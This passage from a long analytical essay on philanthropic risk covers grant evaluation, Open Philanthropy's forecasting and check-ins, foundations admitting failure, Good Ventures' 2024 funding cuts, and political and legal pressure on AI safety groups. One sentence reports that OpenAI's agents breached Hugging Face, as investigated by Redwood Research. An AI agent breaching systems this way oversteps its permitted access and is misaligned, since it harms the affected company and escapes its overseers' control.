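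Walker was a partner in the correction and admits he is biased in its favour. But it is hard to see how Irvine would have changed course without the evaluation. Walker points out that staff who work mainly on one initiative have a personal interest in not exposing its problems, and that grantees rarely want major changes either. His advice includes setting clear interim outcomes, planning an external review halfway through and being wary of requests for more time and money.

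This last piece of advice is hard to apply because researchers who are seven years from a discovery will also ask for more time and money. An evaluator looking at CORAL could see within a year or two how much teaching the children were getting, and a programme with little teaching was unlikely to improve their schoolwork. Basic research may offer no such early sign. A foundation can apply Walker's advice to both kinds of project only if it is willing to judge them by different indicators and to admit that for some projects it has no useful indicator.

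### How Open Philanthropy evaluates long shots

Open Philanthropy tried to learn from its grants without requiring each one to show early success, and it chose grants accordingly. Toner explains that it was especially interested in people and organisations that seemed unusually competent and shared its values. If they were good enough, staff did not worry much about whether their idea looked strong. Staff also favoured projects that filled a gap in a field. Neither criterion required a track record or strong evidence that the approach worked.

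This lets a funder support people whose project has no convincing indicators, but it also makes the funder's mistakes harder to detect. If the project fails, staff can still believe they backed the right people, and may keep believing it through several more grants.

Written forecasts offer some protection. In an October 2016 post, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the organization's decisions relied crucially on uncertain, subjective judgments. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018) describes how program officers scored their original numerical predictions when a grant came up for renewal and tried to answer the questions they had raised at the start.

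A common way to score a forecast is to count success as 1 and failure as 0, then square the difference between the result and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. If a project fails, an officer who gave it a 10% chance of success gets 0.01 and an officer who gave it an 80% chance gets 0.64. The first officer scores well despite having backed a project that failed. A funder that scored its staff this way would penalise overconfidence instead of failure, and officers would have less reason to oversell their projects.

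Forecasts have limits as a way to evaluate grants. At Open Philanthropy, officers scored their own forecasts. A forecast that a group will hire three researchers by next year is easy to score, but the result is weak evidence of whether the research will matter. And if an officer honestly gives a project a 10% chance of success, it will lose its grant unless the officer's superiors are willing to approve projects with those odds.

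When Open Philanthropy began making grants, its staff expected to review each one in depth and publish the results. By 2018 they had decided this wasn't worth the effort. Davis explains that long shots often fail simply because they were unlikely to succeed. Instead, staff held an informal call with each grantee about every six months and noted three things. An "update" was news that made them more or less hopeful about the grant. A "lesson" changed how they thought the organisation should give, and they expected most grants to produce none. They recorded "impact" only when they were reasonably confident that the grant had made the world better or worse, so publishing a paper or filling a post didn't count.

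Some grants gave clear results. Open Philanthropy spent $3 million on campaigns to persuade American companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More than 200 companies made pledges, which the Department of Agriculture expected to affect about 225 million hens. That is just over a cent per hen, if the grants caused all the pledges. But Davis notes that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once the first companies pledged, which happened before Open Philanthropy's money arrived.

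Another grant shows that even Open Philanthropy could face the same problem as the research project above. Protect the People, a group that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, aimed to place 150 farmers in 2016 but placed 58. American farmers were less interested than expected, and the visa process was harder. Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant, mostly for these reasons. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms obtained 59 more visas for Haitians. The decision may still have been right, but Open Philanthropy made it before it knew the whole result.

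Most check-ins were less informative than these. Grants for advocacy or for building a new field rarely produced clear successes or failures, and Open Philanthropy renewed several without major good or bad news. Renewing them is sensible if nothing important could have happened yet. But a weak grantee could keep its funding for years this way, because an informal call every six months is unlikely to expose someone who is good at describing progress. This approach saves the funder and its grantees a lot of paperwork, but it depends heavily on the officer's judgment.

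Open Philanthropy also changed who wrote the public explanations of its grants. At first, the program officer wrote a single document that made the case to senior staff and later explained the grant to the public. Karnofsky worried that officers might avoid grants that looked too hard to explain publicly, especially when the case rested on many small pieces of information. So the organisation had officers write an internal case for the people who had to approve the grant. Once those people had accepted its main ideas, other staff wrote a version for publication.

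### Who admits to failure

If foundations published their failures, they could learn from one another, and an officer with a failed grant might feel less alone. In a Center for Effective Philanthropy survey of 145 foundation chief executives, 94% called transparency important and 61% thought that being more candid about how they assess their own performance would make them more effective, but only 35% said they shared those assessments (*Grant Makers Applaud Transparency, but Most Don't Practice It, Study Says*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2016). The researchers found information about unsuccessful projects on 5% of the foundation websites they examined.

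Nearly a third of the executives said their staff lacked the time to be more open, but nearly a quarter said that nothing was stopping them. Pressure from boards may be another reason. In the 2018 survey, 37% of the 119 executives admitted hesitating to share failures, and 34% felt pressure from their boards to withhold information about them. A president who has to hide a failed programme from the public is unlikely to encourage programme officers to propose another one that will probably fail.

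Foundations are reluctant to admit failure partly for reasons other than pride. The leader of one community foundation feared losing donors. The president of the Baptist Healing Trust, a health funder in Tennessee, wanted to publish lessons from programmes that hadn't worked, but was wary of publicly shaming grantees. A funder's frank account of what went wrong could make it harder for a grantee to raise money elsewhere.

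A few foundations have published their failures anyway. In 2007 the Carnegie Corporation described its disappointing support for constitutional reform in Zimbabwe, and Irvine published Walker's account of CORAL. Irvine gave Walker access to internal documents and let him reach his own conclusions. James Canales, Irvine's president, wrote in the foreword that the report revealed many of the foundation's shortcomings. He had been vice president when the programme began and accepted his share of the responsibility. He remarked that foundations find it much easier to criticise their leaders' predecessors.

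The Hewlett Foundation commissioned a similar report on its Neighborhood Improvement Initiative, which spent ten years and $20 million on three poor neighbourhoods in the San Francisco Bay Area. Life there improved, but less than the money and effort had led people to expect. Rick Cohen (2011), in *Foundations Embrace Failure*, writes that readers widely regarded the report as candidly self-critical. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes*, leaders from Irvine and Hewlett said they had published their reports partly to encourage a more open culture in philanthropy.

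Neither foundation seems to have suffered much for these reports, and both won some respect, though the people in Pasadena who had quarrelled over the YMCA building did not choose to have their dispute published. But these were the easiest sort of failure to admit, because both programmes were large, well-meaning local projects that staff had expected to work. Admitting that such a project fell short shows honesty, but it does not show that the foundation would knowingly fund something with a 10% chance of success.

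Hewlett had a harder time in 2014, when it closed its Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative, an eight-year, $12 million attempt to get 10% of individual donors to pay more attention to evidence about charities. Larry Kramer, Hewlett's new president, said evaluations had shown that the program would miss its goal. Schambra attacked this explanation in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program* (2014). A 2010 study had already reported that only 3% of donors gave on the basis of charities' relative performance. Hewlett continued the program at the time under its then president, Brest, who believed in high-risk, high-reward grants, but four years later it cited the same study as a reason to stop. Schambra suspected that the real reason was the change of president, and complained that Hewlett had released its evaluation with large parts removed.

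Outsiders could not easily tell who was right. Brest might have been persisting with a sensible long shot or ignoring bad news, and Kramer might have been following the evidence or using it to drop his predecessor's project. The question would have been much easier to settle if Hewlett had published an estimate in 2006 of the initiative's chance of success and said what evidence would lead it to stop. Kramer said that Hewlett would remain open even at the risk of being misunderstood. Other foundations may have noticed that the trade press attacked Hewlett after it published part of an evaluation, but did not attack foundations that closed programmes quietly.

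Funders can also admit failure to avoid blame. In the 2017 Chronicle article that describes Robin Hood's rule, the historian Benjamin Soskis observes that donors who admire technology start-ups can treat failure as a sign of courage. Mark Zuckerberg spoke of what he had learned from his disappointing attempt to reform the schools of Newark, New Jersey, but rarely of the disruption to families there. When the Gates Foundation admitted mistakes over the Common Core, a set of national school standards, it regretted how it had prepared and consulted teachers, but not its support for the standards. A funder that talks proudly about failing may take more risks, but it may also be less careful about risks to other people.

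### Open Philanthropy's retreat from explaining every grant

Open Philanthropy set out to be much more open than other foundations. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. An early post republished by Open Philanthropy describes how GiveWell's founders had wondered why large foundations wrote so little about their reasoning. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth write-up of most of its grants. According to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, it made exceptions when a write-up would take too much staff time or when the grantee was uncomfortable with the contents.

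Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that detailed write-ups would no longer be the default, partly because the work had become harder to explain. Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken more than 70 hours of his time and still gave only a broad outline of the case. Since general readers never saw the full argument, few could offer useful criticism, and most of it came from specialists the staff already knew. Some write-ups could also help a grantee's opponents or provoke hostility.

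Separating decisions from public write-ups also made publishing more work. When officers wrote one document for both purposes, publishing it took little extra effort. After the change, other staff had to write a second document that nobody inside the organisation needed. The reform was meant to free officers from thinking about the public, but it weakened the practical case for publishing anything.

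Open Philanthropy continued to list the date, amount and recipient of almost every grant, with delays in a few sensitive cases, and to publish annual reviews and its reasons for choosing each field. It still wrote at length about some grants, and Toner reports that it was more likely to do so for those that were large, controversial or interesting. In its newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) said it would send updates monthly instead of quarterly because it had more news to share.

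It is hard to tell whether the retreat from openness made Open Philanthropy bolder. Karnofsky feared that having to explain grants publicly would discourage staff from making unusual ones, but he gave no example of a grant that it had prevented. Open Philanthropy also made its first grants on AI risk while detailed write-ups were still the default, so openness can't have ruled out such grants. Public explanations did take time, though, and the projects that were hardest to explain took the most.

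Interviews with other funders suggest that privacy can help. *Foundation Transparency* (Reid 2018) appears to draw on the same 51 interviews as the Nonprofit Quarterly study of 33 adventurous foundations. Only half of the foundations had websites, and several forbade grantees to acknowledge their grants in public. People at the foundations said a low profile left them freer to experiment and to make grants that would be politically awkward for others. One grantee said that a call from the mayor might sway a community foundation but not a private one. However, foundations have an obvious interest in defending their privacy, and a foundation can also be private while making the same safe grants every year.

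When a funder is selective about which results it publishes, the public loses the ability to judge its record. In 2018 Open Philanthropy decided to give priority to publishing results with unusually clear or large lessons. These are more interesting to read than a list of grants that led nowhere, but outsiders can't use them to work out how often the organisation's bets succeed, or whether grants it gave a 10% chance of success really had a 2% chance.

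A funder could report its record without explaining every grant. Some years after making a batch of grants, it could publish a line or two on each, giving the odds of success its staff had given it and what happened. Nobody would have to persuade the public that a strange idea had been a good one. Grantees might object to seeing "10%" beside their names while raising money from other people, but the funder could publish only totals, for instance that staff had given sixty projects a 10% chance of success and four had succeeded.

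## Reputational and political exposure

A grant can do what its funder hoped and still damage the funder. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on AI policy in Washington. Fellows went on to jobs at the Defense Department, the State Department and two congressional committees that were crucial to writing rules for AI. These placements led to a press report that described the programme as one piece of a "sprawling web of AI influence" that Open Philanthropy had built.

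An effective grantee often works against someone's interests. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A company that dislikes such an investigation can easily find out who funds it.

Funders also get blamed for what a grantee does with other people's money. Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Good Ventures, says many people in San Francisco revile him and his colleagues for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Their only connection with Boudin was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported him. Moskovitz did not vote for Boudin. He and his colleagues published a statement explaining this, which he says helped only a little.

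Someone has to write such statements, answer journalists and reassure other grantees. A foundation can leave much of this to its press office, but a living donor can't delegate all of it, because the questions are about the donor.

### How one grant endangers the others

A failed grant costs a foundation the money it spent, but an embarrassing one can also make its other grants less useful. Officials may refuse to meet grantees who had nothing to do with the embarrassing grant, good applicants may stay away, and a donor may lose patience with the whole field.

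Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million each, and an ordinary grant does one unit of good. One of the 100 is an unusual project that would do two units on average, but has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that makes the other 99 grants 10% less effective. The expected damage is 0.1 × 0.1 × 99 = 0.99 units, so the project's net value is 1.01 units, hardly better than an ordinary grant. If the scandal would make the other grants 20% less effective, the net value falls to 0.02 units.

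The funder in this example is risk-neutral. It judges projects only by their expected value, so it would fund one with a 90% chance of failure if the average result were good enough. Even a funder that is indifferent to failure can therefore have a sound reason to fear embarrassment.

Spreading money over many grants protects a funder against failure but makes embarrassment more likely. The fifty long shots in the earlier example were very unlikely to all fail. If each also had a 2% chance of causing a scandal, however, the chance of at least one scandal would be 64%.

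Nobody knows how much harm a scandal would do, so a nervous funder can justify almost any refusal by assuming it would do a lot. Fowler doubts that embarrassment does lasting damage, and that view is more convincing for a foundation with its own endowment than for an organisation like Open Philanthropy, whose main donor could stop giving.

The damage can also spread between funders that outsiders associate with each other. Many of the people who built Open Philanthropy were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* credits this connection with putting the organisation years ahead on AI safety. But the connection also tied its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, to other people's scandals. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed,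 he found that outsiders treated him as sharing the worldview of its founder, another large donor to the movement.

### Good Ventures leaves some of its causes

Good Ventures showed how much a donor's feelings about exposure can matter when it announced in June 2024 that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", or parts of its existing fields, and would not by default enter new fields in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field. Good Ventures said rapid expansion had stretched it too thin, and its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more and had time to engage with. It added that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

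The sums were small for a funder of this size. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists expenses of $377 million in 2024, and 5% of that is about $19 million. One critic estimated that Good Ventures granted about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, which would raise the limit to about $30 million. The foundation had assets of $7.94 billion, so it was not short of money.

Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). He apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for not anticipating it better. He said Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", meaning its leaders' time and energy. He also called such heavy reliance on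 one funder a structural risk.

Berger gave the example of research on digital minds, a new field that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. It studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Neither organisation published a full list of the sub-causes with the announcement, but readers worked out that they included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost an important source of funding for its work on both. Another funder, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support its insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

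Some readers thought the notice was too short. One compared the withdrawal with a mass layoff, which in the United States requires more notice than dismissing a single worker because many people in the same field will be looking for work at once. Grantees who lose the same large funder also have to look for new funding at the same time.

### What Moskovitz wanted to avoid

Moskovitz explained himself at length in the comments on Berger's post. He later deleted his account, and the site now lists his comments and some by other people as anonymous, according to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. The comments below are identifiably his because he writes as the donor or other people reply to him by name.

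A reader had suggested that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that the donors did not value the work. Moskovitz answered that he thought all of it was valuable in expectation. At first he broadly agreed with a second suggestion, that the donors were worried about their public reputation and about "weird" projects that might harm them in other ways. He added that such projects could also harm the whole movement. Research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that worries about AI were about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

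He soon withdrew that answer because readers took it to mean that the cuts were all about public relations, which he insisted was too narrow. He was also limited by energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he wrote "are more finite than capital". One burden was his anxiety about possible retribution for his political work at national level. Another, unrelated to publicity, was deciding whether to fund insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about this for a long time and still wasn't convinced.

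For a donor short of time rather than money, a low-cost project can be a poor choice if it takes too much attention. Suppose one grant costs $1 million, takes an hour of the donor's time and does ten units of good. Another costs $100,000, does two units and takes twenty hours, because the donor has to study an unfamiliar subject and then defend the grant to critics. The second does twice as much good per dollar but only a hundredth as much per hour. A donor who cares only about results could reasonably choose the first.

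Another reader objected that most of the hostile press had concerned work Good Ventures was keeping, especially on AI risk, so the cuts would do little to stop it. Moskovitz accepted that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but thought that doing less would attract less. He said the cuts fell where conviction was low and the potential for pain was greatest. AI safety caused plenty of pain, but he believed in it strongly enough to put up with that, and he said Good Ventures would still fund many weird things.

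He was also tired of feeling responsible for other people's choices, and he didn't want to learn that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He seems to have had in mind groups connected with the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI risk. In his view, the community made too much room for people with fringe opinions. He and his colleagues had first tried narrower cuts, but they could not predict well enough which grants would cause trouble. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust grantees by default, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either.

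He eventually wrote that he would "prefer to leave potential value on the table than persist in that situation". He no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if supporting it seemed to have positive expected value. Unlike the imaginary donor, who was only saving time, he was knowingly giving up some expected good to avoid a burden. Donors have every right to do this, but those who do are no longer aiming only at expected value.

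### Habryka's account and the replies

Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, the rationalist community's main online forum, was among the organisations that could no longer get Good Ventures' money through Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, says in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a good project also had to be *obviously* unlikely to cause embarrassment, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

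If Habryka is right, staff will turn down many harmless projects. Suppose an officer has 100 worthwhile proposals, of which 60 are plainly harmless, 35 are harmless but need explaining, and 5 would embarrass the donor. An officer who can explain the doubtful ones in conversation can get all 95 harmless projects approved. One who can't will propose only the first 60, giving up 35 harmless projects to avoid 5 embarrassing ones. The donor may not know about those 35.

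Habryka also disputed that the change simply reduced the number of priorities. Lightcone works on AI safety, which remained a priority, yet Open Philanthropy could not recommend grants to it. He thought Good Ventures was instead excluding certain associations and certain conclusions that people might reach while pursuing the same aims. Moskovitz largely conceded the point, writing that he had needed to use broad strokes because he could not know all the grantees.

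Habryka told Moskovitz that the changes were also making staff and grantees more cautious about other things. Moskovitz trusted this report, acknowledged "a chilling effect from my decisions" and offered to try to reduce it. That effect might be larger than the effect of the cuts themselves, because people who do not know exactly where a donor's limits are have to stay well inside them. Moskovitz declined to give details because critics would use them against him.

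Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode in reply to Habryka but sent a written response. The hosts called their own episode one-sided. Habryka is also a hostile source, since his organisation lost money and he thinks Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world is bad, even apart from Good Ventures' limits. In the online discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener objected that the phrase "became more concerned about his reputation" left out much of what Moskovitz had said. The listener tentatively suggested that Moskovitz felt morally responsible for where the money went and found it draining to answer for things he had no time to examine. Another participant replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture.

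The listener's reading fits Moskovitz's words better. But Habryka's main claim, that staff could fund only what was obviously safe, doesn't depend on the donor's motives. An officer who can't ask the donor has to play safe whether the donor fears bad press or a guilty conscience. The evidence for this claim is thin, since it comes from one aggrieved grantee, but Berger's announcement of a higher bar for grants that used up Good Ventures' bandwidth gives it some support.

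In his post series *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, disputed a claim that Good Ventures avoided any policy work even slightly to the right of centre. He said this was far from true, though Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors, and he thought the shortage was of promising projects, not money. One critic replied that there might be few good projects because founders expected no support. Another said that such a dominant funder should be open about what it won't fund, so that others can fund that work.

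On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was reopening some areas to funding. Good Ventures was now willing to support work on digital minds, and would consider, case by case, more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas such as research on the long-term future. The announcement did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationalist groups. Open Philanthropy did not think the change mattered much in practice, because it was already working more with other donors.

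For nearly sixteen months, then, a field went without its most likely large funder, although no evaluation had found anything wrong with the field. The decision came from a living donor rather than a board of cautious trustees. Before the change, according to a critic in the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, Good Ventures had rejected almost none of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. The donor's support had made it possible to fund AI safety and shrimp welfare without convincing an establishment board, but no institution protected the grantees when the donor grew tired of answering for such grants. A living donor can remove institutional caution, but funding then depends on one person's reputation, conscience and patience.

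### Federal pressure on foundations

Moskovitz's worry about political retribution looks less eccentric after 2025 and 2026, when American foundations faced the Treasury reviews and criminal investigations described earlier. Prosecutors and Congress have also looked into the funding of left-wing groups. The best-known case concerns Neville Roy Singham, a technology entrepreneur based in Shanghai who has funded socialist organisations across the United States. Nomani (2026), in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*, reports for Fox News that a federal grand jury in Manhattan is investigating him for alleged financial crimes. The report relies on unnamed sources, and an investigation does not mean that he has been charged.

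In August 2026 two organisations in Singham's network, BreakThrough News and The People's Forum, objected to subpoenas from the House Ways and Means Committee. They argued that the subpoenas violated the First Amendment and compared them to the anti-communist inquiries of the McCarthy era (Dorgan, 2026, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*). Singham's alleged links to China make his case unlike that of most foundations.

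Congress has also questioned organisations much closer to the mainstream. A tracker kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) includes letters asking a children's hospital and a health centre about gender-transition care and their federal funding. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee complained to the Commerce Department that left-wing activists had taken over bodies that set technical standards. A foundation that supports such an organisation may escape the inquiry, but it has to consider what the grantee could lose, because a hospital that depends on federal money has far more at stake than a foundation with an endowment.

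*Gilded Giving 2026*, by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, sorts the reactions of wealthy donors and foundations into accumulation, capitulation and solidarity. Accumulation means letting assets grow while giving little away. Capitulation includes staying silent, changing the mission and complying with demands before anyone makes them. Solidarity means speaking out, giving more, replacing lost federal money and supporting groups that defend democracy. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) consider solidarity all too rare.

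The think tank campaigns for changes to charity law and gets money from the Wallace Global Fund, whose help the report acknowledges, so it is not neutral. Its figures on how much the largest foundations pay out are mostly for 2024, before the recent pressure, so they can't show how foundations reacted to it. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a foundation might keep quiet out of fear or to better protect its grantees. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's 2026 study of boards suggests that pressure doesn't make everyone more cautious, since some chief executives responded to the events of 2025 by wanting their trustees to take more risks.

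Political pressure discourages foundations from making controversial grants much more than from making grants that are likely to fail. A foundation that fears the government can still fund ten years of research on an obscure disease, which will probably fail but is unlikely to offend anyone. The same foundation may drop a legal-aid programme that is almost certain to help people. It could become more willing to risk failure and less willing to risk political trouble in the same year, and a single measure of its "appetite for risk" would miss both changes.

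### Legal pressure on AI safety groups

Groups that want stricter rules for AI have faced legal pressure from OpenAI. In 2025 the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from changing its nonprofit structure. OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits were connected to Musk. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and said OpenAI was trying to intimidate them.

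At least two of the seven were funders. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* names the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and has made grants for AI safety research. The San Francisco Foundation had argued that OpenAI's assets were built up for a charitable purpose. After the subpoena, it posted an extract of the NBC report on its website.

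OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a group with a staff of three that supported a California bill on AI safety. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to him personally. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life (quoted by thezvi in the newsletter *OpenAI #15*).

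The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that recipients said OpenAI had asked for private communications about a state bill and for information about their contacts and funders. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to preserve evidence and find out whether competitors were behind its critics. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk early in his dispute with OpenAI. That gives OpenAI a plausible reason to question Encode, but doesn't obviously explain why it needed communications about the bill.

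Either way, the burden falls mostly on the grantee. A company with hundreds of lawyers can easily send a subpoena that a staff of three may spend weeks answering. A funder of this kind of advocacy should probably budget for legal help as well as salaries, and expect its own name to come up.

Six House members also urged the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy, including Singham's network, in a letter of 21 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They asked whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents, and whether nonprofit structures were hiding foreign influence. They named no AI safety funder, and they criticized foreign state media for opposing export controls, which many people in AI safety support. But such an inquiry could include advocates on either side, and a group with one foreign donor might have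 to explain itself.

None of this is evidence that the government has punished a foundation for funding AI safety. The subpoenas came from a private company in a civil case, and the letter is only a request for an investigation. But a cautious trustee may notice that opponents of AI groups now ask who funds them, and may not wait for proof of punishment before avoiding such grants.

### Sharing or hiding the exposure

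Moskovitz's preferred remedy was for more donors to support the same causes. They would share the expense and the other burdens, including the work of persuading people and defending grants. Berger invited other donors to come forward for the same reason. If five separate funders each make ten of the fifty grants described earlier, each funder's chance of a scandal falls from 64% to 18%, and a scandal threatens only a fifth of the grants.

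This works only if outsiders can tell the five apart. Moskovitz noted that having FTX as a second large funder had not protected him. A reader of the 2024 discussion added that newspapers called a conference venue an effective altruist project whether or not Open Philanthropy paid for it. The same reader said new donors might be less careful than Good Ventures about what reflected badly on everyone else. Habryka doubted that a new donor could give independently through Open Philanthropy, since its staff would still think about Moskovitz's reputation. He recommended that a donor of more than about $200 million set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz thought several donors could share one organisation, and offered to leave its board.

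Anonymous gifts seem to offer more complete protection, though the secrecy may not last. A private foundation has to list its grants on its tax return, but an individual can give through a donor-advised fund without being named. Nomani reports that Singham sent $285 million to nonprofits through a Goldman Sachs philanthropy fund and two shell corporations, and journalists still traced it. OpenAI has also used subpoenas to seek the names of funders. Once a hidden donor is identified, the secrecy becomes part of the story, even if the gift was ordinary.

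Anonymity also keeps useful information from the public. If a rival company secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI, legislators would want to know, however good the campaign's arguments were. The San Francisco Foundation and OpenAI might agree about that. Anonymity is easier to defend for a gift to a laboratory studying a strange disease than for a gift to a group trying to change the law.

A donor could instead give a large sum to an independent intermediary and let it choose the grants. In the 2024 discussion, a reader suggested that Good Ventures endow such an organisation and tell critics that it did not control the decisions. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept this answer, and he thought they were right. The trouble over Boudin supported their view, because people blamed the donor for a decision the grantee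 had made on its own, years later and on another subject. Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would remain exposed, and thought that adding layers merely to hide an association would damage trust. He still favoured an endowment because it would create a funder that Good Ventures could not later overrule.

An intermediary might reduce a donor's workload more than it protects the donor's reputation. If the donor has no power over the grants, nobody can ask the donor for an exception or demand a change of mind, and the donor has no need to study causes such as shrimp welfare. But Moskovitz also felt responsible for where his money went, and giving up control would not have removed that feeling and might have made it worse.

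None of these arrangements fixes the problem Habryka described, that staff avoid doubtful projects because they can't find out what the donor would accept. To fix it, the donor and staff need to agree on limits in advance. They could write down which subjects are off limits, which need a conversation first and which staff may decide on alone, and set aside a few hours a month for the doubtful cases. In the earlier example, discussing each of the officer's 40 doubtful proposals for half an hour would take 20 hours and save 35 good projects. The donor could also agree beforehand to stand by a certain number of embarrassing grants a year, much as Open Philanthropy once promised to defer to its officers on a tenth of their grantmaking.

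Such limits would help applicants most if the funder published them. Moskovitz had a reason not to, because each published exclusion gives critics something to argue about. A funder could instead tell applicants privately, early enough to save them from writing a hopeless proposal. But people who never apply would still have to guess, and so would other donors who might have filled the gap. Good Ventures said publicly that its withdrawal was no judgment on the grantees' work. This probably helped the grantees raise money elsewhere, and it did Good Ventures little harm.

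A more general objection is that reputation is one of the few things that hold foundations accountable. Donors who could escape all embarrassment might fund more strange and valuable research, but they could also more easily fund something harmful and deny all knowledge of it. Critics still have someone to question when several named donors share the exposure, or when donors work within an agreed limit on risk. Anonymous gifts remove that accountability, and intermediaries set up to keep donors' names out of the press remove most of it.

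## Endowments, spend-down horizons and legal form

Reputation matters most to funders that expect to be around for a long time, and most foundations expect to last forever. Exponent Philanthropy's *Should Your Foundation Exist Forever?* cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of funders planned to exist in perpetuity and 16% were undecided. Another 9% planned to spend down, meaning to use up the whole endowment by a set date or within the donor's lifetime. Funders planning to spend down expected to close in 13 years on average.

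A perpetual foundation has to live off its investments. If they return 5% a year after inflation, it can spend 5% a year and be as rich in a century as it is now. If they return 3% and it still spends 5%, it will lose almost half its purchasing power in 30 years. Trustees who care about the distant future therefore have a reason to keep spending low, even when good projects come along.

US law requires a private foundation to spend at least about 5% of its investment assets each year on grants and other charitable activities. *Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) reports that Congress set the minimum at 6% in 1969 and that it fell to 5% in 1976. A foundation that spends more than the minimum can count the excess towards later years' minimums for up to five years.

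Many of the largest foundations spend little more than the 5% minimum. Collins and colleagues put the median payout in 2024 at 5.1% for the 144 foundations with endowments above $1 billion. TIFF's *Sustaining Spending in a Normalizing Return Environment* gives about 7.1% for private foundations in general. The second figure may be higher because it includes foundations that are closing and others that pass on new gifts as they arrive. Boards often defend the 5% as their fiduciary duty, but Buchanan (2026), in *A Call for Higher Payout from a Believer in Perpetual Foundations*, thinks they misunderstand the term.

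A perpetual foundation doesn't have to choose safe grants, because a failed grant costs the endowment no more than a successful one. But the wish to last affects risk indirectly, by keeping the annual budget small, so that a large bet takes up more of it. A foundation that will still need the goodwill of officials and applicants in forty years also has more to lose from a scandal than one that will close in four.

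### What a closing date does to the budget

Suppose an endowment earns a return r each year, and the foundation wants to make equal annual payments that use up the money in T years. The share of the original endowment that it can pay out each year is

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T).

When T is very large, (1 + r)^−T is close to zero, so the payout is about r. With a shorter horizon, the foundation also spends some of the endowment itself each year. The table shows what a $1 billion endowment could pay for at a return of 5% after inflation.

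| Horizon | Annual payout | Annual budget | Share of one year's budget taken by a $25 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 5.0% | $50 million | 50% |
| 50 years | 5.5% | $55 million | 46% |
| 20 years | 8.0% | $80 million | 31% |
| 10 years | 13.0% | $130 million | 19% |

A foundation that plans to close in 10 or 20 years can afford much larger risky grants than a perpetual one, but planning to close in 50 years hardly changes the annual budget. Closing lets a foundation spend its money sooner, but a perpetual foundation will have spent as much in total after about 32 years as one that closed after 20.

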